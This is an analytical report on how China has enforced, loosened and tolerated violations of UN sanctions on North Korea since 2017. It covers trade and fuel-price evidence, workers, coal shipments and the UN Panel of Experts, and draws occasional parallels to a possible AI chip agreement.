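China's imports from North Korea fell gradually during 2017, apart from a jump in August just before the full coal ban took effect. By December they were 83% lower than a year earlier. The Security Council had also banned seafood in August and textiles in September, which together had usually made up 30 to 40% of North Korea's exports. Chinese customs recorded no textile imports from there after 2017.

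China's exports fell less because the UN still allowed many of them, including food. William Brown of the Korea Economic Institute found that in 2018, sales of sugar, grain and soybean oil continued much as before, while sales of banned industrial goods nearly stopped. China recorded exports of 20 trucks, compared with the usual 6,000. Exports of electrical machinery, which includes phones and computers, fell from $338 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2018. Exports of data-processing equipment alone fell from $38 million to $472,000, a drop of almost 99%.

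Computers are the closest item in these figures to AI chips. Their near-disappearance suggests that Beijing can stop official trade in electronics within months when it wants to. It is weaker evidence that Beijing can stop smuggling, since a box of processors would be easier to hide than a truck.

### What the figures leave out

Recorded imports can fall because trade stopped or because it continued unrecorded. 38 North's 2020 analysis assumed that customs officers applied the bans at official crossings but that the authorities generally ignored widespread smuggling. If so, the customs figures reflect enforcement only at official crossings, where it was stricter.

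The largest known gap in China's trade data is crude oil. China stopped reporting these exports around 2014, but analysts think it sends about 520,000 tonnes a year, mostly through an old pipeline. The UN cap of 525,000 tonnes was just high enough to allow that amount. China has hidden sensitive trade before. For four months in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, Chinese customs recorded all trade with the country under a category for unspecified parts of Asia. The merchandise figures also omit tourism and the wages of North Korean workers in China, and may omit some aid.

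North Korea's trade deficit is a further reason for caution. In 2018 China recorded exports to North Korea worth about ten times its imports from there, and nobody has fully explained how North Korea paid. It may have used Chinese credit or aid, savings held abroad, or income from exports that bypassed customs.

Fabric sales are one way to detect the hidden trade. Before the textile ban, Chinese firms sent fabric to North Korean factories, which sewed it into clothes and shipped them back. Fabric sales should have collapsed if the ban had ended this business, but they fell by just under a third in 2018 and recovered somewhat in 2019. 38 North infers that most of the garment trade continued secretly, and that smuggling must have been cheap and fairly safe, because clothing makers have thin profit margins and could easily have bought elsewhere.

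#### Fuel prices as a check

Katzeff Silberstein looked at market prices for petrol and diesel in three North Korean cities, reasoning that lasting price changes probably reflect Chinese supply. The state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation cut its fuel sales to North Korea in May and June 2017 and suspended them in late June, before the UN had set any cap on refined fuel. The company reportedly cited doubts about whether North Korea could pay, but Katzeff Silberstein thinks the timing suggests a political motive.

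After the nuclear test of 3 September 2017, the price of petrol rose from 14,300 won a kilogram to over 20,000 in mid-September and about 24,000 in mid-October, then settled at 15,000 to 17,000. Army stockpiling and private hoarding explain some of these movements, and a market price cannot show which government office restricted supply. But the prices come from inside North Korea, so they do not depend on Chinese statistics. NK News' *This is what sanctions enforcement looks like* also treats May to December 2017 as a period of effective Chinese fuel embargo and the high point of Beijing's enforcement.

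### The cost to North Korea

The most detailed estimate of the economic damage is in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023). North Korea publishes almost no economic data, so they used satellite images of its lights at about 1:30 in the morning to estimate factory activity. To find where the bans should hurt most, they calculated how much each of 174 counties relied on industries whose exports the UN had banned, using a list of 2,960 companies that two state newspapers had mentioned since 2000.

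Counties more exposed to the export bans lost more light between 2013 and 2019, about 2.9% for each additional 10 percentage points of exposure. Kim and colleagues converted this into output using the relationship between light and GDP in similar Chinese counties. They then built a model of trade between North Korean counties and the outside world, to include indirect effects such as factories losing customers elsewhere in the country. They estimate that the 2016 and 2017 bans reduced manufacturing output by 12.9% and real income from manufacturing by 15.3%. The export bans alone account for about half of each loss.

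The estimates rely on rough substitutes, using the number of newspaper mentions for the size of a firm and Chinese data on what industries buy from each other for the missing North Korean data. The effect on light shrinks to about a third of its size when the calculation controls for each county's earlier brightness and other characteristics. If the government subsidised factories that lost imported parts, the estimated fall in output would be 9.6%. South Korea's central bank, using other methods, put the decline in manufacturing from 2017 to 2019 at 16.3%.

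Kim and colleagues also collected prices for 72 products in six cities. Goods that North Korea could no longer legally import became about 38% more expensive on average. Their prices doubled between the last quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2018, just after the final UN resolution, and were still high when the data ended in 2019. The increase appeared in the provincial cities but not in Pyongyang, perhaps because the government moved supplies to the capital.

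China accounted for about 95% of North Korea's recorded trade, so effects this large would be hard to explain if China had mostly pretended to enforce the sanctions. But North Korea's economy did not collapse. China's sales of permitted goods held steady in 2018 and grew by more than 10% in 2019, and food prices were stable. The bans made industry poorer but did not cause the shortage of foreign currency that many analysts had expected.

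### Why Beijing tightened

Legal duty explains little of the change. The 2016 coal ban was as binding as the later ones, and China made full use of the ban's exception. In 2017, China suspended coal imports while the UN still allowed it to buy more, and cut fuel sales months before the UN required it to.

The nuclear and missile tests cannot explain the change by themselves either. North Korea carried out nuclear tests in January and September 2016, and China's purchases of its coal reached a record between the two. The 2017 tests of an intercontinental missile in July and a nuclear device in September, the North's sixth and last nuclear test, were more alarming, but Beijing had acted on coal and fuel before July. The tests may have mattered most because of how Washington reacted to them. In an analysis for Brookings (2019), Evans Revere attributes China's shift to the fear that Kim Jong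 Un's conduct could bring chaos to China's border and leave Korea united under an American ally. Katzeff Silberstein also thinks Beijing acted more out of concern about the confrontation between Washington and Pyongyang than out of respect for UN rules.

To press China, Trump threatened war, offered a better trade deal in return for help, and sanctioned a Chinese bank, according to The Atlantic's *Why China Isn't Doing More to Stop North Korea*. In September 2017 the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned of more sanctions on China if it did not follow the UN sanctions. An executive order that month let Washington cut foreign banks off from the American financial system for dealing with North Korea. Inhan Kim (2020), in *Trump power*, argues that China enforces sanctions when its own needs and American pressure both favor enforcement, and that before 2017 the pressure was weak and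 North Korea's nuclear capabilities were still limited.

The banking measures fit this account best. Chinese banks had much to lose in the United States, and they acted in the same two weeks as the new threats. But those two weeks also followed a nuclear test and a new UN resolution, so the timing does not show how much the threats contributed. Many in China also see secondary sanctions as foreign law applied on Chinese soil, according to a Harvard Kennedy School interview. Beijing could respond to such sanctions by cooperating less.

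China's bad relations with Kim Jong Un best explain the timing of the coal suspension. Five days earlier, Kim's half-brother Kim Jong Nam, who had been under Chinese protection, was murdered, and South Korea blamed the North Korean government. North Korea had also just tested a missile. Xi Jinping had so far avoided meeting Kim Jong Un, and North Korean state media responded to the suspension by accusing China of "dancing to the tune of the U.S."

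Commercial motives look like a weaker explanation. CSIS's *The Meaning of China's Coal Ban on DPRK* notes that China had too much coal and was closing hundreds of mines. But a coal surplus would not explain the fuel cut, and the ban lost Chinese buyers a cheap supplier of anthracite, a hard coal that made up most of the trade.

Most plausibly, Beijing took the first steps because it was angry at Pyongyang and wanted to placate the new American president, then went much further in the autumn because it feared war and financial penalties. The evidence does not allow a more exact division between these causes.

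### When enforcement loosened

Dates for the loosening vary because China did not relax everything at once. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The state of the sanctions on North Korea* (April 2018) found that China was still enforcing the sanctions far more than in the past. By then Kim Jong Un had first visited Xi, in late March, and fuel prices had dipped slightly. DIIS's *Sanctions are an important tool in China's North Korea diplomacy* cites an NBC News report that China had been easing off since March, when the United States and North Korea announced plans for a summit.

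China's clearest break from tighter enforcement came in June 2018. Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore on 12 June. Pacific Forum (2018) reported that China immediately called for the UN to ease sanctions and worked with Russia against American efforts to tighten the limits on petroleum. On 19 June, the day of Kim's third visit to China, petrol in North Korea was selling for under 6,700 won a kilogram, less than half its earlier price and lower than in January 2017. A source told the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that Chinese oil shipments had doubled after the visit. Petrol prices rose again in the autumn, reaching about 15,200 won in late December.

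Official imports did not recover. In the first half of 2018 they were 88.7% lower than a year earlier, even as relations improved, according to The Japan Times (2018), and they were down by about as much at the end of the year. Coal smuggling seems to have resumed later than fuel smuggling. South Korean researchers cited by Haggard and Zhang estimated that North Korea smuggled in $152 million of refined petroleum in 2018 but smuggled out no coal. For 2019, they estimated smuggled coal exports at $116 million. Haggard and Zhang therefore see the failed second summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un, in Hanoi in February 2019, as the turning point. They suggest that China came to regret its pressure on North Korea and, as its relations with Washington worsened, became less willing to enforce its commitments.

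This sequence suggests that American penalties were not enough to keep China's enforcement strict. The executive order remained in force in June 2018, and Washington was still demanding full enforcement. But by then North Korea had stopped testing, war looked less likely, and Xi and Kim Jong Un had repaired relations. Katzeff Silberstein concludes that Chinese pressure "waxes and wanes with geopolitical tensions", and the fuel prices broadly support this.

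The same pattern would be a serious weakness in a chip agreement, though this is an inference from the sanctions record. A ban on coal purchases starts to cost the target money again as soon as enforcement resumes, but a buyer that acquires thousands of chips during a summer of lax enforcement can keep using them for years.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Crude oil would be the best test of Beijing's intentions, because a state company controls the pipeline and smugglers are not involved. Monthly flows would show whether the government cut supplies after the September 2017 test and restored them after the Singapore summit. By one estimate, the pipeline needs at least 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes a month in summer, and 80,000 in winter, to avoid clogging, so even a determined government could not have stopped the flow entirely.

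Records from individual banks could isolate the effect of American penalties. If fear of those penalties drove the tightening, banks with large dollar businesses should have dropped North Korean customers before small banks with none. Both should have dropped them at the same time if Beijing's own orders drove it. The full text of the central bank's instruction would also help, because the reported passages fit both explanations. In them, the central bank calls North Korean business a matter of "national-level politics and national security" and also warns banks of economic losses and damage to their reputation.

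A third test would compare 2017 with a period when North Korea was testing missiles but was on good terms with China. In 2022 it launched intercontinental missiles again, and China joined Russia in vetoing new sanctions. That suggests missile tests alone do not lead China to act against North Korea, but voting on new sanctions is different from enforcing existing ones. North Korea had closed its own border in January 2020 because of the pandemic, which cut trade so sharply that changes in Chinese enforcement are hard to detect for the next few years.

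## North Korea since 2018: are the violations policy or weak control?

Since China's enforcement loosened in 2018, North Korea has continued to sell coal, buy fuel above the UN limit, send workers abroad and launder stolen money. Much of this happens on Chinese territory or in nearby waters. Judging whether Beijing allows these violations or fails to prevent them requires knowing what Chinese authorities could have seen and stopped, which differs for coal shipments, workers' travel and cryptocurrency transfers.

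### Fuel

The most striking estimate concerns fuel, but it is also the hardest to use against China. In June 2026 Yoo Yong-won, an opposition member of South Korea's parliament, released an assessment by the country's National Intelligence Service. The agency estimated that North Korea imported more than seven times the annual cap of 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum in 2025, which would be over 3.5 million barrels, according to Asia Today's *South Korean lawmaker says North Korea evaded U.N. sanctions* (2026). Governments had reported only 483,139 barrels to the 1718 Committee.

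The estimate combines deliveries from China and Russia, and Russia has reported none since early 2024. The reported barrels therefore probably came from China, and on paper China would have stayed just within the limit. The other three million could be Russian, Chinese or both. Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026) describes China as North Korea's main supply route for oil but does not give each country's share. Press accounts of the assessment do not explain how the agency reached its number, and Yoo was using that number to attack the South Korean government for imposing no new unilateral sanctions.

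Some of the smuggled fuel passes from ship to ship at sea, mostly in the East China Sea and the Yellow Sea but also off the coasts of Russia and North Korea, according to *China's Disruption of Maritime Sanctions Enforcement* (Yang 2024). The ships often disguise their identity or broadcast a false position. China has limited authority over foreign tankers on the high seas, but it can act against any ship that flies its own flag. A November 2023 AP investigation, *China supported sanctions on North Korea's nuclear program*, found that China regularly ignored satellite photographs and tracking data that showed Chinese-flagged vessels exchanging goods with North Korean ships. The Panel of Experts had compiled this evidence, so Beijing had the information and the power to act against at least those ships.

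### Coal

South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, some of it on Chinese ships. It also says that sellers have recently labelled the coal as Russian to find more buyers in China and elsewhere. Even if all 1.5 million tonnes went to China, that would be less than a tenth of what China bought from North Korea in the last nine months of 2016.

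The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a group based in Seoul, considers the estimate of 1.5 million tonnes a "bare minimum". That amount would fill fewer than 40 bulk carriers in a year, at about 39,000 tonnes each. Reuters' *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) summarises a report by NKHR and Data Desk, a British research group, that counted the large ships visible in satellite images of five North Korean ports. Sightings rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025. At Nampo, the main coal port, they rose from 554 to more than 3,000.

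The count is good evidence that the ports are busier, but weaker evidence of coal sales to China. It includes every large cargo ship, whatever its cargo or destination. North Korea has shipped large quantities of shells and missiles to Russia since September 2023, which would add to the traffic. A count of sightings can also rise just because satellites take more pictures. NKHR and Data Desk also used tracking data to follow sanctioned ships, and found up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019.

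The Open Source Centre, a non-profit research group, found a more direct link to China. Its head, James Byrne, briefed the Security Council in May 2025. The United Nations' *Persistent Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons by Pyongyang Continues to Undermine Global Non-proliferation* reports that the group had tracked six named ships since October 2024 as they carried North Korean coal and iron ore to foreign ports, including Chinese ones. The ships broadcast false positions while they loaded, which the group showed by comparing their signals with satellite images.

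False positions and false papers partly excuse Chinese customs officers, because a cargo that looks Russian on every document may well pass inspection. But a small research group worked out where these ships had been, and China has far more satellites and inspectors. After Byrne named the ships in front of a Chinese diplomat, the excuse no longer applied to their later visits.

In 2019, North Korean ships anchored openly in Chinese waters. Nichols (2020) reported for Reuters on photographs of them in the Panel of Experts' annual report. On 10 October 2019, eight North Korean vessels, several carrying banned coal, were anchored off Ningbo-Zhoushan, one of the world's busiest ports. A month earlier, ten had anchored near the port of Lianyungang. Other photographs showed floating cranes helping to move coal from ship to ship. UN resolutions require a state to inspect cargo from North Korea in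 its territory, so China had a duty to board these ships.

An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that a Security Council member had repeatedly alerted Chinese warships, in real time, to ships entering Chinese waters after breaking the sanctions. Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had received these alerts and acted on them. The ministry replied that China implemented UN sanctions and that the information came from "a member state" and was not the panel's own opinion. The photographs did come from an unidentified government, but the ministry did not address the alerts or explain what the ships were doing in Chinese waters.

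Weak control does not easily explain the violations near Ningbo. The city is far from the North Korean border and does not depend on trade with North Korea, so local officials had little reason to protect that trade. The ships stayed in one place, in daylight, near a port that China polices closely.

### Workers

The UN deadline for sending North Korean workers home was 22 December 2019. In January 2020 a senior American official accused China of failing to send all of them home. Washington believed that about 50,000 had been working there. In a letter to the 1718 Committee that March, China said it had met the deadline. Nichols saw the letter, which China had asked the committee to keep private.

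The best recent estimate is in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September. It puts the number of North Korean workers in China at 20,000 to 70,000, more than in any other country. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the team expects the number to grow. The team used public sources and information from its eleven member governments, and says it could not independently verify every media report it used. The total is uncertain, but the new arrivals matter more for judging whether the violations are China's policy, because new workers coming through its border posts are much harder to overlook than workers who stayed after 2019.

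Chinese officials seem to have counted these workers themselves. The Outlaw Ocean Project's *The North Koreans Behind Global Seafood* reports that in 2022 officials running pandemic quarantines recorded about 80,000 North Koreans in Dandong alone. According to Daily Maverick, someone in the government accidentally published the tally online. If the figure is right, Dandong had more of these workers over two years after the deadline than the monitoring team's highest estimate for all of China today.

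#### Who hires them and who lets them in

Most of the workers are in factories, construction and restaurants, according to the Lowy Institute's *North Korea's overseas workers fund the regime*. In September 2026 Chinese brokers were openly advertising them on WeChat, China's main messaging app, listing their ages, skills and numbers. Before the pandemic, employers often kept hundreds of workers in one factory, but they have begun to spread small groups across many sites.

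Radio Free Asia's *Internal ledgers show how Pyongyang steals wages from its workers in China* (2026) describes a leaked contract, signed in May 2025, between a North Korean labour agency and a clothing company in Liaoning, the province that includes Dandong. The company agreed to pay the agency 3,500 yuan (about $525) a month for each skilled worker and 4,000 yuan for each "assistant", who according to Radio Free Asia was an agent of North Korea's security ministry sent to watch the others. The North Korean state keeps about 90% of the wages. A second leak reported by Radio Free Asia, which ETTV America's *無視聯合國制裁？* (2026) relays, lists about 7,000 workers sent between 2024 and March 2026 to an economic development zone in Tumen, in neighbouring Jilin province. They made clothes, electronic components and household goods, and processed seafood.

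Local governments appear to be deeply involved. Daily NK, an outlet that relies on anonymous sources in North Korea and China, reported in the summer of 2026 that about 10,000 North Korean workers had crossed into Dandong in a month. They came in convoys of up to ten buses, mostly around five in the morning. It said Chinese companies now had to report the number of workers and their entry date to the local government and get its approval first. Most workers entered as "industrial trainees", a status for people learning a skill, but went straight to factory jobs. Daily NK's source thought the central government probably knew and was content to leave the matter to local officials.

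All of this comes from one source, and the numbers do not quite fit. The source's daily average of 500 to 600 people would add up to at least 15,000 in a month unless the buses often did not run. But other reports describe the same method. Korea Daily's *North Korea dispatches 500 workers to China for first time since pandemic* reports that some 500 workers passed through the customs post at Hunchun, in Jilin, over two days in August 2024, and that Chinese buses went to the North Korean side to fetch them.

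Local officials have their own reasons to help. Oh Gyeong-seob, a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification, told Daily NK that factories in China's three north-eastern provinces are short of labour because people are moving away. In 2019, as the deadline approached, a source in China told Daily NK that municipal officials in Tumen and Hunchun were trying to keep their North Korean workers. Hunchun had 6,500 of them.

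On other occasions the authorities have enforced the ban. When a garment factory in Liaoning tried to bring in about 100 North Korean women, local authorities refused the visas and cited UN sanctions, according to Daily NK's *China blocks North Korean factory workers en masse*. Police in Dandong carried out several mass deportations in February 2025, according to Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations*. The article adds that North Korean workers must notify local police before leaving their workplace or dormitory, even to go shopping.

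The Chinese state therefore knows where the workers are, since police register their outings and border officers stamp their papers. Control could still be weak if Beijing does not know when a city government approves a factory's request, or does not make the city comply with sanctions. China's treatment of other North Koreans suggests that Beijing could enforce compliance. China has forcibly returned at least 1,076 people since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *No Letup in Forced Returns to North Korea* (2025). CECC, a US commission on China, says that Chinese authorities sometimes pay for information about North Koreans in hiding, who take far more effort to find than workers living together in a dormitory.

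### Stolen money and IT workers

North Korea now earns more from computer crime than from coal or factory labour. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that the monitoring team found North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The team estimates that North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from all overseas labour in 2025.

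The thieves steal cryptocurrency all over the world, but they need people who will exchange it for ordinary money without asking who they are. AP found Chinese brokers in several American criminal cases. A 2020 indictment accused two of them of laundering more than $100 million, and a 2023 indictment accused a Chinese middleman of helping to convert stolen funds into dollars. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes Pyongyang as connected to a money-laundering system in mainland China.

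Weak control is most plausible in this channel. The brokers work outside banks and exchanges, the money crosses borders in minutes, and underground bankers have plenty of customers besides North Korea. Beijing also has little obvious interest in helping hackers rob exchanges. But Anthony Ruggiero, a former US Treasury official, told AP that Chinese banks are less strict with North Korean business "because the Chinese government is not pushing them". He was accusing the government of having other priorities, not of approving of the laundering.

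IT workers are a separate case because they are physically in China. North Korea sends them abroad to take remote jobs under false names, and most of those the monitoring team traced went to China. They may earn up to $10,000 a month, many times what a seamstress earns. They are harder to find than factory workers because they need only a flat and an internet connection, but foreign governments have told Beijing about them. In September 2026 the team named Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina as the countries that had taken meaningful steps since its report on IT workers a year earlier (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). Pakistan opened a case against an alleged helper and Argentina froze assets. The team did not name China, the largest host.

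### Encounters at sea

Since 2018 several American allies have sent ships and aircraft to the waters around China to watch for illegal transfers. They photograph ships and report them, and rarely do more. Chinese forces have confronted the patrols repeatedly. Yang lists these incidents:

| Date | Patrol | What the patrolling country reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Canadian aircraft | Chinese aircraft flew too close and used improper language on the radio |
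| June 2019 | Two Canadian ships | Chinese ships and aircraft followed them; two fighter jets came within 300 metres |
| April to May 2022 | Canadian aircraft | Repeated close passes, some of which forced the crew to change course |
| October 2023 | Canadian aircraft | A fighter jet came within 5 metres and released flares |
| November 2023 | Australian warship | A Chinese destroyer used sonar while divers were in the water, causing minor injuries |
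| June 2024 | Dutch warship and its helicopter | Chinese forces approached both |

China calls the patrols a pretext. It accused Canada of entering its airspace "in the name of implementing resolutions" and the Netherlands of "falsely claiming to be carrying out a U.N. mission". Yang argues that Beijing cannot openly oppose the enforcement of resolutions it voted for, so it attacks the enforcers' motives. To show that the missions are genuine, she points out that New Zealand's flights alone observed four ship-to-ship transfers and reported 33 vessels suspected of violations.

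These encounters are the clearest evidence since 2018 of central policy. Fighter pilots and destroyer captains answer to the national military command, and no town on the Yalu River profits from what they do. But the policy may have little to do with North Korea. China objects to foreign military aircraft near its coast whatever they are looking for, and its suspicion of the patrols has some basis, since a British warship sailed through the Taiwan Strait after finishing its sanctions patrol. Driving off the patrols protects smugglers whatever China's motive, but that doesn't prove China intends to protect them.

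Beijing could remove the doubt by patrolling the same waters itself. If it objected only to foreign warships, it would have good reason to send its own coastguard, because that would remove the foreign navies' justification for coming.

### The case for policy

Former UN investigators make the strongest case that China intends the violations. Aaron Arnold, who served on the Panel of Experts, told AP that the evidence of Chinese links was overwhelming and that "it's very hard to say it's not intentional". Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, drew the same conclusion from China's answers to the panel's questions. In 2022 Beijing said it could not provide port records for several North Korean ships because the panel had not given their registration numbers, which anyone can look up from a ship's name. When asked about garment companies that probably employed North Koreans, Beijing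 replied that the panel had given the names only in Korean and English, and that China's company register uses only Chinese.

China usually reports that its investigation found no evidence of wrongdoing, and gives no details. A customs service that lacked staff or information would probably ask for help, or report that it had found some violations but not others. In the summer of 2023, the United States and other democracies wrote to Beijing that they were "disappointed" that ships with a documented history of violations were still using Chinese ports and waters.

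Chinese prosecutions are also hard to find. The cases AP cites against Chinese brokers and traders were brought by the United States, mostly against people who live beyond the reach of its courts. China may have punished some offenders quietly, as it has done when issuing orders on North Korea, but secret punishment does little to deter other brokers.

The argument shows that Beijing refuses to help investigators, but not why. Its stonewalling would look the same whether it wanted the trade to continue, wanted to hide the failures of its own officials, or objected on principle to answering charges that come from American intelligence.

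### The case for weak control

Those who doubt that Beijing directs the trade can point to Dandong, a city on the North Korean border. In November 2026 the city announced that it would simplify customs procedures for small-scale trade and make more use of a new bridge to North Korea over the next five years (Hou 2026, *Dandong outlines plans to boost trade with North Korea*). Such trade can be legal, but a city that wants more trucks to cross faster has little reason to search each of them thoroughly.

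*Chinese authorities seize smuggled goods bound for North Korea* (Hou, 2026) describes a truck that Dandong customs stopped earlier that year with 15 types of smuggled goods hidden behind its declared cargo. Officers seized various machines but let household goods through. A source told Daily NK that Chinese customs often blocks production equipment, medical devices and construction machinery, which then travel by unofficial routes. If Beijing wanted North Korea to have these machines, its officers would not confiscate them and drive up their price.

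China has also told the UN, through one of its ambassadors, that it "sustained great losses" by enforcing the sanctions. The collapse of its recorded imports from North Korea in 2018 supports part of this claim. The losses fell mostly on China's north-east, where officials now have an incentive to recover them in ways that do not show up in customs data.

Weak control explains smuggled machinery well and some of the money laundering, but not the coal ships anchored off Ningbo. It explains the workers only if "weak" means that Beijing chooses not to overrule its provinces. The circulars that Niu traced already reach every provincial government, so Beijing could send an order to Liaoning and Jilin through the same channel.

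Toleration fits the evidence better than a directed campaign or an inability to enforce the rules. On this reading, Beijing does not organise most of the violations. It enforces the rules on goods it considers sensitive, leaves the rest to local officials and businesses, and steps in when the trade becomes embarrassing or relations with Pyongyang worsen. Workers cross before dawn and enter as trainees because the authorities want to be able to deny the practice. For the other party to an agreement, this toleration is closer to policy than to weakness, since Beijing could end much of the trade but has decided that it is not worth doing.

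### Tests of intent

The clearest test would be an order from Beijing for factories to send their North Korean workers home. If arrivals in both Liaoning and Jilin then stopped within weeks, the earlier arrivals must have had Beijing's consent. If arrivals stopped in only one province, local control would matter more than critics allow. The border closure of 2020 stranded thousands of workers whose contracts had run out, and many of those who left between 2023 and 2025 may simply have been going home after the border reopened. Their departures may therefore not show that Beijing ordered a stop.

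Prosecutions would also help show whether the violations are policy or weak control, depending on who the defendants were. A government that wants control but lacks it would prosecute both the brokers and the officials who approve the trainees. One that tolerates the trade would occasionally convict a small smuggler, and would prefer charges unrelated to sanctions, such as tax evasion. Beijing could easily publish the verdicts, and a record covering many years would be hard to fake. Washington would likewise learn more from a few published convictions of chip dealers than from an annual statement of compliance, though no source makes this connection to chips.

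The easiest test is to check how Chinese ports treat ships that have been identified to China. Governments and research groups have given China the names of dozens of vessels, some of them publicly. If a port turned these ships away once it had their names but still missed unfamiliar ones, it would be short of information. Lack of information would not explain why a port kept admitting ships it had been told about. The 25 foreign visits that NKHR and Data Desk counted in 2025 could partly answer the question if they were broken down by country and matched with the dates on which Beijing learned each ship's name.

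## How China treats the bodies that monitor sanctions

Outsiders have supplied most of the evidence of Chinese violations, and until April 2024 the most authoritative were UN investigators. A chip agreement would also need people to check on Chinese firms and report what they found. China's treatment of the UN investigators, and of the group that replaced them, is the best available evidence of whether Beijing would allow such monitoring.

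### Investigators and committee

The UN Secretary-General appointed the Panel of Experts' eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel could name a ship in a report, but only the 1718 Committee could put it on the sanctions list, and any committee member can block a listing.

A member can also stall a proposal by placing a "hold" on it. In December 2025 the United States proposed listing seven ships that it accused of breaking the sanctions. China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June, according to Security Council Report. That gave the ships six more months of trading without a UN listing. Niu found in 2024 that the committee had not agreed to list any new company or other entity since 2018, because the major powers were divided. On 1 May 2026 the committee still had no chair for the year, according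 to Security Council Report, because Council members could not agree on how to share out such posts.

According to Niu, China and Russia have also used a disagreement over converting tonnes to barrels to obstruct the committee's notice that deliveries of refined petroleum have reached the UN cap. The committee is supposed to send this notice to all member states, which must then stop their sales immediately. The cap is in barrels, but suppliers may measure their deliveries in tonnes, and a tonne of petrol fills more barrels than a tonne of heavy fuel oil. China meanwhile sent the committee its own export figures every thirty days, as the rules require, so it could meet its reporting duty while obstructing the notice that would have required sales to stop.

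The question of units was real but easy to solve. The committee could have fixed a conversion rate for each type of fuel and asked suppliers to state which type they had shipped. The dispute went on anyway, which suggests that China and Russia cared less about the rate than about the stop order.

### How China answered the Panel

China has answered a larger share of the panel's requests than its critics imply. In its 2014, 2015 and 2016 reports, the panel published tables of the requests it had sent to governments for inspections and meetings. By Niu's count, China answered 15 of 19 requests and the United States answered 2 of 7. Member states as a whole answered 50% of requests in the 2014 report, 44% in the 2015 report and 29% in the 2016 report.

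These numbers show that China did not simply ignore the panel. But a reply that denies everything counts the same as one that encloses a ship's logbook, so the numbers don't measure how useful China's answers were. The tables also end before the broad trade bans of 2017, which gave the panel far more reason to look at Chinese ports and companies. Niu judges from the text of later reports that China kept answering relatively actively. However, Penton-Voak described replies in which Beijing asked for ship registration numbers that anyone could look up, and those would also count as answers.

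Some Chinese replies to the panel contained evidence. After North Korea paraded long-range missiles on Chinese-made lumber trucks, China provided the end-user certificate, in which the buyer had declared that the trucks would carry timber. This helped China because it suggested that North Korea had deceived the seller. In smuggling cases, China checked ship registrations, port records, logbooks and certificates of origin.

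China was much less cooperative about what the panel published. Niu reports that China held up the panel's final reports in 2010 and 2011 and often pressed the panel to remove embarrassing material. This was usually evidence of possible Chinese violations, such as satellite photographs of North Korean ships passing coal to Chinese-flagged vessels. In 2020 a panel report appeared online but was removed later that day because China had reservations about its findings. The panel's members were supposed to be independent, but the Chinese expert sought instructions from China's UN mission while the panel negotiated its text.

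Niu links the growing number of objections to China's rivalry with the United States. The experts' objections peaked in a report written between February and August 2021, when Beijing and Washington were quarrelling and China's relations with North Korea were improving. Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, since the delays of 2010 and 2011 came long before relations with Washington became this bad. China seems to have objected from the start to UN publications that accused Chinese firms, and to have objected more often as such accusations became more politically damaging.

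### The veto of May 2022

On 26 May 2022 China vetoed a resolution on North Korea for the first time. The United States had drafted the resolution to impose new sanctions after a series of missile launches, which by the US count included six intercontinental missiles that year. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against.

In 2017, China and the other permanent members of the Security Council voted for resolution 2397, which provided for further limits on oil if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. Ishikane (2022) reminded the Council of this provision in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*. The limits still needed a new vote to take effect, so China could still change its mind.

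China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, argued that more sanctions would not solve the problem. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022), he said that North Korea had taken steps to reduce tension in 2018 and that the United States had failed to reciprocate. He blamed the crisis on "flip-flop" American policies. He also said that China had offered to support a presidential statement, a formal text that the Council adopts by consensus, and had joined Russia in proposing a resolution to ease humanitarian hardship in North Korea. Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt resolution on DPRK sanctions* (2022) reports that he called the existing resolutions "an integral whole" and said governments should not reduce them to sanctions alone.

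China's alternative, a presidential statement, would not have kept the 2017 promise, because it could not have lowered the oil cap. Zhang had a point, though, that the promise did not commit China to every measure in an American draft. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the United States had proposed milder press statements after many earlier launches and had been told that even these might destabilise the peninsula. When the UN General Assembly debated the vetoes that June, an American diplomat called the explanations for them "not credible", while a Chinese diplomat called his country's vote "entirely reasonable and justified", according to DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto*.

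### The end of the Panel

By March 2024 the panel was investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons, and its annual mandate was about to run out. The clearest evidence of what China wants from a monitor comes from the negotiations over the renewal, which Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) pieced together. China apparently made three requests:

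- The panel should stop producing a midterm report, which would have left one report a year.
- The 1718 Committee should have to endorse each report before it went to the Council.
- The committee should report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90.

The second request would have changed the panel most, because it would have given any committee member the formal power to hold back a report naming the member's own companies. China had been pressing the panel informally for years to remove passages that named Chinese companies.

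Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council renewed them. The United States, which was drafting the text, rejected this proposal and China's second request, but it accepted the 120-day cycle, agreed to make the midterm report confidential, and added a sentence saying that the Council was ready to review the sanctions by April 2025. China and Russia had twice objected to earlier versions, saying that the drafters had not adequately addressed their concerns.

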